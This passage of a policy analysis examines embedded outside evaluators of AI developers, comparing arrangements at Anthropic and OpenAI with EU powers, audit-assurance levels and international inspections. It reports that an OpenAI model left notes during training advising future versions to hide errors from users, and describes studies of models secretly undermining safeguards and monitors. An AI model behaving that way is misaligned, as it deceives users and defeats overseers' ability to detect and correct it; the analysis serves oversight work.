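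Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business. It may satisfy the condition on payment, but only narrowly. Anthropic doesn't need to promise more money for a favorable report, because it can choose another evaluator after an unfavorable one. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also received ordinary fees, and they reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

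### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's second arrangement is closer to what Amodei proposed. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

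Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can dispute. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level.

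The three levels let Anthropic get to know an evaluator before trusting it with more, but they also make promotion a reward that Anthropic controls. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic in that review, much as an inspector who wants a job at a laboratory has a reason to be lenient there.

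METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was in talks to take part using its own funds. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's ties are less direct than Accenture's, since it wouldn't lose a client by criticising Anthropic. But cultural capture doesn't require payment, and the people who can assess frontier models often share friends, former employers and beliefs about AI with the people who build them.

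Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He thought six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

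Six people who each work 200 days a year provide 1,200 person-days. If they did nothing but read records of AI agents' activity, at an hour each, they could read about 185 a week. That would give them an 84 per cent chance each week of finding at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of records, but leave no time to interview anyone or run their own tests. METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent, whereas bank examiners have legal powers.

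### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. It admitted four organisations, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The two organisations are still negotiating a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
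- Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's tests of finished models are good enough. It expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to study how the results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some.

Goodfire's task is closer to consulting than to inspection. OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, but Goodfire reportedly declined.

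Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Its six researchers will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that their recorded reasoning would reveal any attempt. These claims are worth testing. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun during training to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

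Apollo can examine relevant code, training data and the model's recorded reasoning, and it can question versions of a model saved partway through training. This access covers only the models, periods and claims that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when supplying it is technically impractical. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

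The rules on talking to staff are stricter than those on data. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently.

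Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the logs for that weekend fall within the agreed period, Apollo can check them and publish what it finds. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, which OpenAI can refuse to do. If it refuses, Apollo can tell the public that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. But readers would not learn what the engineer said, and the engineer would know that OpenAI had seen the request.

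Requiring confirmation is defensible, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. Nuclear and laboratory inspectors also look for records that support what staff tell them. But those inspectors can demand the records, while Apollo may have to ask the company for permission to see them.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

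thezvi's more serious complaint is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first task Amodei gave embedded evaluators. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour and wanted to examine internal incidents. Apollo's team will provide 24 staff-months of work, less than half the lowest estimate that Stein and colleagues' experts gave for auditing a single model in full. That may be enough to test four claims, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an inspection of the company.

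### Who controls what evaluators publish

As recently as 5 October, before these agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to two people cited in a Reuters report published in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

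The companies' main worry is that evaluators will reveal trade secrets, which is a real risk because the design of a leading model could be worth billions to a rival. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety problem. If a new design hides more of a model's reasoning, for example, the public would want to know that monitoring has become harder, while the company would want to conceal how the design works. A report could probably describe the loss of monitoring without the technical details, but at present the company usually decides what to disclose.

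The dispute over METR's and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much influence a company can have without a veto. The two nonprofits had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, although they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

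They added that their decisions about drafting and redactions had been shaped by a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This unusually frank admission matters more than the redactions themselves. METR had no fee to lose, but it could lose access, both for itself and for others. When evaluators depend on invitations, access can therefore influence them in much the same way as a client's money.

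Negotiators also discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work. This would help prevent theft, but staff may say less when a colleague is listening. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

Another idea was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it applied to individuals, METR could use separate teams, but nobody could compare the two companies' safeguards from direct experience. Five developers with six evaluators each would need 30 different people, in a field that has few to spare. The rule also wouldn't stop an evaluator from joining a rival the day after she left. Paid leave between companies would address that and keep more evaluators available than a bar on whole organisations.

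### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI suspected some of its researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account published in Hindustan Times. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' records. Security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

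OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

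The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled, and they deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from what he shared. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier and had opened the message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access was not the problem.

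Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. People who care about privacy often use disappearing messages, but these also make it harder for a company to investigate a leak. A company must be able to dismiss someone who passes its designs to outsiders. But if it won't say what the people it dismissed did wrong, the remaining staff can't tell how to avoid being dismissed too. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups.

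The effect on an investigation could be large even if OpenAI acted properly. Suppose ten employees know about a hidden failure, and each has a 30 per cent chance of telling an evaluator. If they decide independently, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will tell. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 5 per cent, that probability falls to 40 per cent. If each employee's chance stays at 30 per cent but the company lets the evaluator meet only two of them, the probability is 51 per cent.

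Clear written rules would help both sides. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, so an employee who shares nothing in those categories should be safe. OpenAI employees need approval before a substantive conversation with Apollo. Anthropic's approach is better for inspection because sharing is the default, but it still relies on the company to interpret its own list fairly in a dispute.

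### What the law adds

OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September. The one-page accord is voluntary, and although Trump has called it "morally binding", evaluators cannot enforce it. One of its four safety measures is independent evaluation, but it does not say how evaluators should work, so a developer could claim to comply by inviting an organisation it likes to answer a question it chose.

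Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also investigate models that may pose risks across the Union. The developer has to provide access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

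These powers don't depend on an invitation, so the European Commission need not worry that a harsh report will end its access. But they are better suited to investigating a particular model than to the daily observation that Amodei proposed. The Commission's AI Office is also responsible for encouraging AI development and use in Europe. The US Atomic Energy Commission also combined promotion and regulation, though the AI Office does not build frontier models itself.

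In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would make outside checks compulsory, but Anthropic could presumably hire Faculty again if Faculty obtained a licence. Under California's SB 813, checks would remain voluntary. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have accepted reports of their misconduct. The agency could have noticed when several clients complained about the same auditor, but it would not have learned of a lenient audit from complaints if every client was satisfied.

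Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The law doesn't include embedded evaluators from private organisations, such as METR, in this list. An employee who tells METR about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who tells a government lawyer, although METR would probably understand the problem sooner. A legislature could close this gap by adding approved evaluators to the list.

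California is also suing OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages that OpenAI's assessors cannot read, but it is a slow way to learn about a danger and usually begins after something has gone wrong.

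### The arrangements compared

The table compares the three private arrangements with the Commission's powers. Where no rule is known, the company may have one it has not made public.

| Safeguard | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Parent company sells services based on Claude | Nonprofit; critics point to personal ties | Four outside organisations; OpenAI agrees the scope | Public body that also promotes AI |
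| Teams | Size not announced | Six people | Six from Apollo | Its own staff or appointed experts |
| Rotation | No rule known | No rule known | Short pilots, such as four months or six weeks | No permanent postings |
| Pay | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | EU salary scale for officials |
| Later employment | No limit known | No limit known | No limit known | Officials must report new jobs for two years; the Commission can forbid some |
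| Selection and payment | Anthropic selects and pays | Anthropic selects; METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI selects | The Commission selects and pays |
| Numbers | No minimum known | No minimum known | No minimum known | No fixed number per developer |

The short pilots at OpenAI have the benefits and drawbacks of very fast rotation, except that the assessors need OpenAI's approval to return. If METR's team at Anthropic keeps the same members for years, it will have the drawbacks of slow rotation. It could avoid them by replacing two of its six members each year.

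The easiest gap to close concerns staff who evaluate a developer and later go to work for it. A developer could promise not to hire anyone who has evaluated it in the past year, and an evaluator could publish where its former staff go to work. Neither step would require a new law or reveal trade secrets.

### Levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wants frontier AI developers to undergo regular outside audits, though it does not plan to conduct them itself. Its framework has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much evidence the auditor has and how hard it would be for the company to deceive the auditor.

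At the first level, auditors have limited time and access, as in most outside evaluations so far. At higher levels they see more private information and examine the whole organisation more thoroughly. At the fourth level, verification is continuous and should remain reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. AVERI thinks this would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

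The levels would make it harder for a company to present a six-week review as a full inspection. Transluce's first assessment would probably belong near the bottom, and METR's work at Anthropic somewhat higher. Neither is close to the top, because in both cases the company can withhold important information.

AVERI's assurance levels describe how closely auditors examined a company, not how safe it is, so a developer could receive a high level even if the audit finds that its safeguards are poor. Companies might advertise the level and leave out the findings, so auditors should publish both together. The audits also need independent rechecks, or developers will look for an auditor that awards the same level for less work.

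### Access backed by the government

Another proposal, from the policy analyst Anton Leicht, is for the government to back private evaluators' access to developers. This would put the government's authority behind evaluators who lack their own but have the expertise that agencies find hard to hire.

If METR wanted to see the records of an incident that OpenAI considered outside the agreed scope, it could currently only ask again or tell the public that OpenAI refused. With government backing, METR could take the request to an official, who would hear the company's objections in private and order access if the records mattered. OpenAI could not end METR's assignment in response to the resulting report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, warned that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", and government backing would remove much of this problem.

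One objection is that evaluators would then depend on the government instead. An administration that wanted faster AI development could approve only friendly organisations, or withdraw its support after an embarrassing report. Fixed terms and a right of appeal would reduce this risk. The White House accord could be a starting point, since the developers have already accepted independent evaluation in principle. However, it is voluntary and cannot compel a company that changes its mind.

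Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations. Government backing could concentrate oversight further if it gave METR or Faculty a permanent advantage. Starting new evaluators with smaller developers or narrow back-checks would let them gain experience before they took on a frontier developer.

### Inspections between the United States and China

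The most ambitious proposals are for whole-lab inspections, in which the United States and China would inspect each other's leading AI developers to verify compliance with any agreement to limit dangerous AI research. Inspectors would examine the entire organisation, including its computers, records, experiments and staff, because a developer could submit one model for testing and keep a more dangerous one elsewhere.

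Trade secrets are a much greater obstacle to international inspections than to domestic ones. Anthropic will not show the design of its models even to METR, an American nonprofit whose staff it chose to admit, so it is very unlikely to show it to Chinese officials. Chinese companies would be no more willing to admit Americans. Each government would also suspect the other of sending intelligence officers, who could look for weaknesses in a developer's security during a visit.

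A partial solution from arms control is to let inspectors answer a narrow question without seeing everything. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The inspectors checked what left the plants without learning how the missiles worked. Inspectors at an AI developer might similarly measure how much computing each project used without reading its code.

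The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country protect secrets during an inspection by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors can still take samples from a pipe. The same approach works less well at an AI company when the violation is in the code, because inspectors would see little more than an office if the developer logged off its computers. They would need software that could search the records for forbidden work and report only whether it found any. Each side would have to examine the software in advance and be sure that the other had not tampered with it.

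The other main objection is evasion. Inspectors can watch the gates of a missile plant, but a developer can copy a model to another building in minutes. Suppose a country has 20 data centres large enough for forbidden research, secretly uses one of them for it, and must let inspectors into five chosen at random each year. The inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of visiting the right one in any year and a 58 per cent chance over three years, if the research stays there. Even if they visit it, they could miss the research if the country had time to delete the files. If that data centre is not on the inspectors' list, they cannot choose it.

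Inspections would need to be combined with other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use, satellite images and reports from employees. A large secret project would be hard to hide from all of these, but a small one might go unnoticed. Whole-lab inspections look more promising for limiting the largest training runs than for banning particular experiments. Domestic inspectors could test much of the method before foreign inspectors use it, because a technique that cannot protect Anthropic's secrets from METR is unlikely to protect them from a foreign government.
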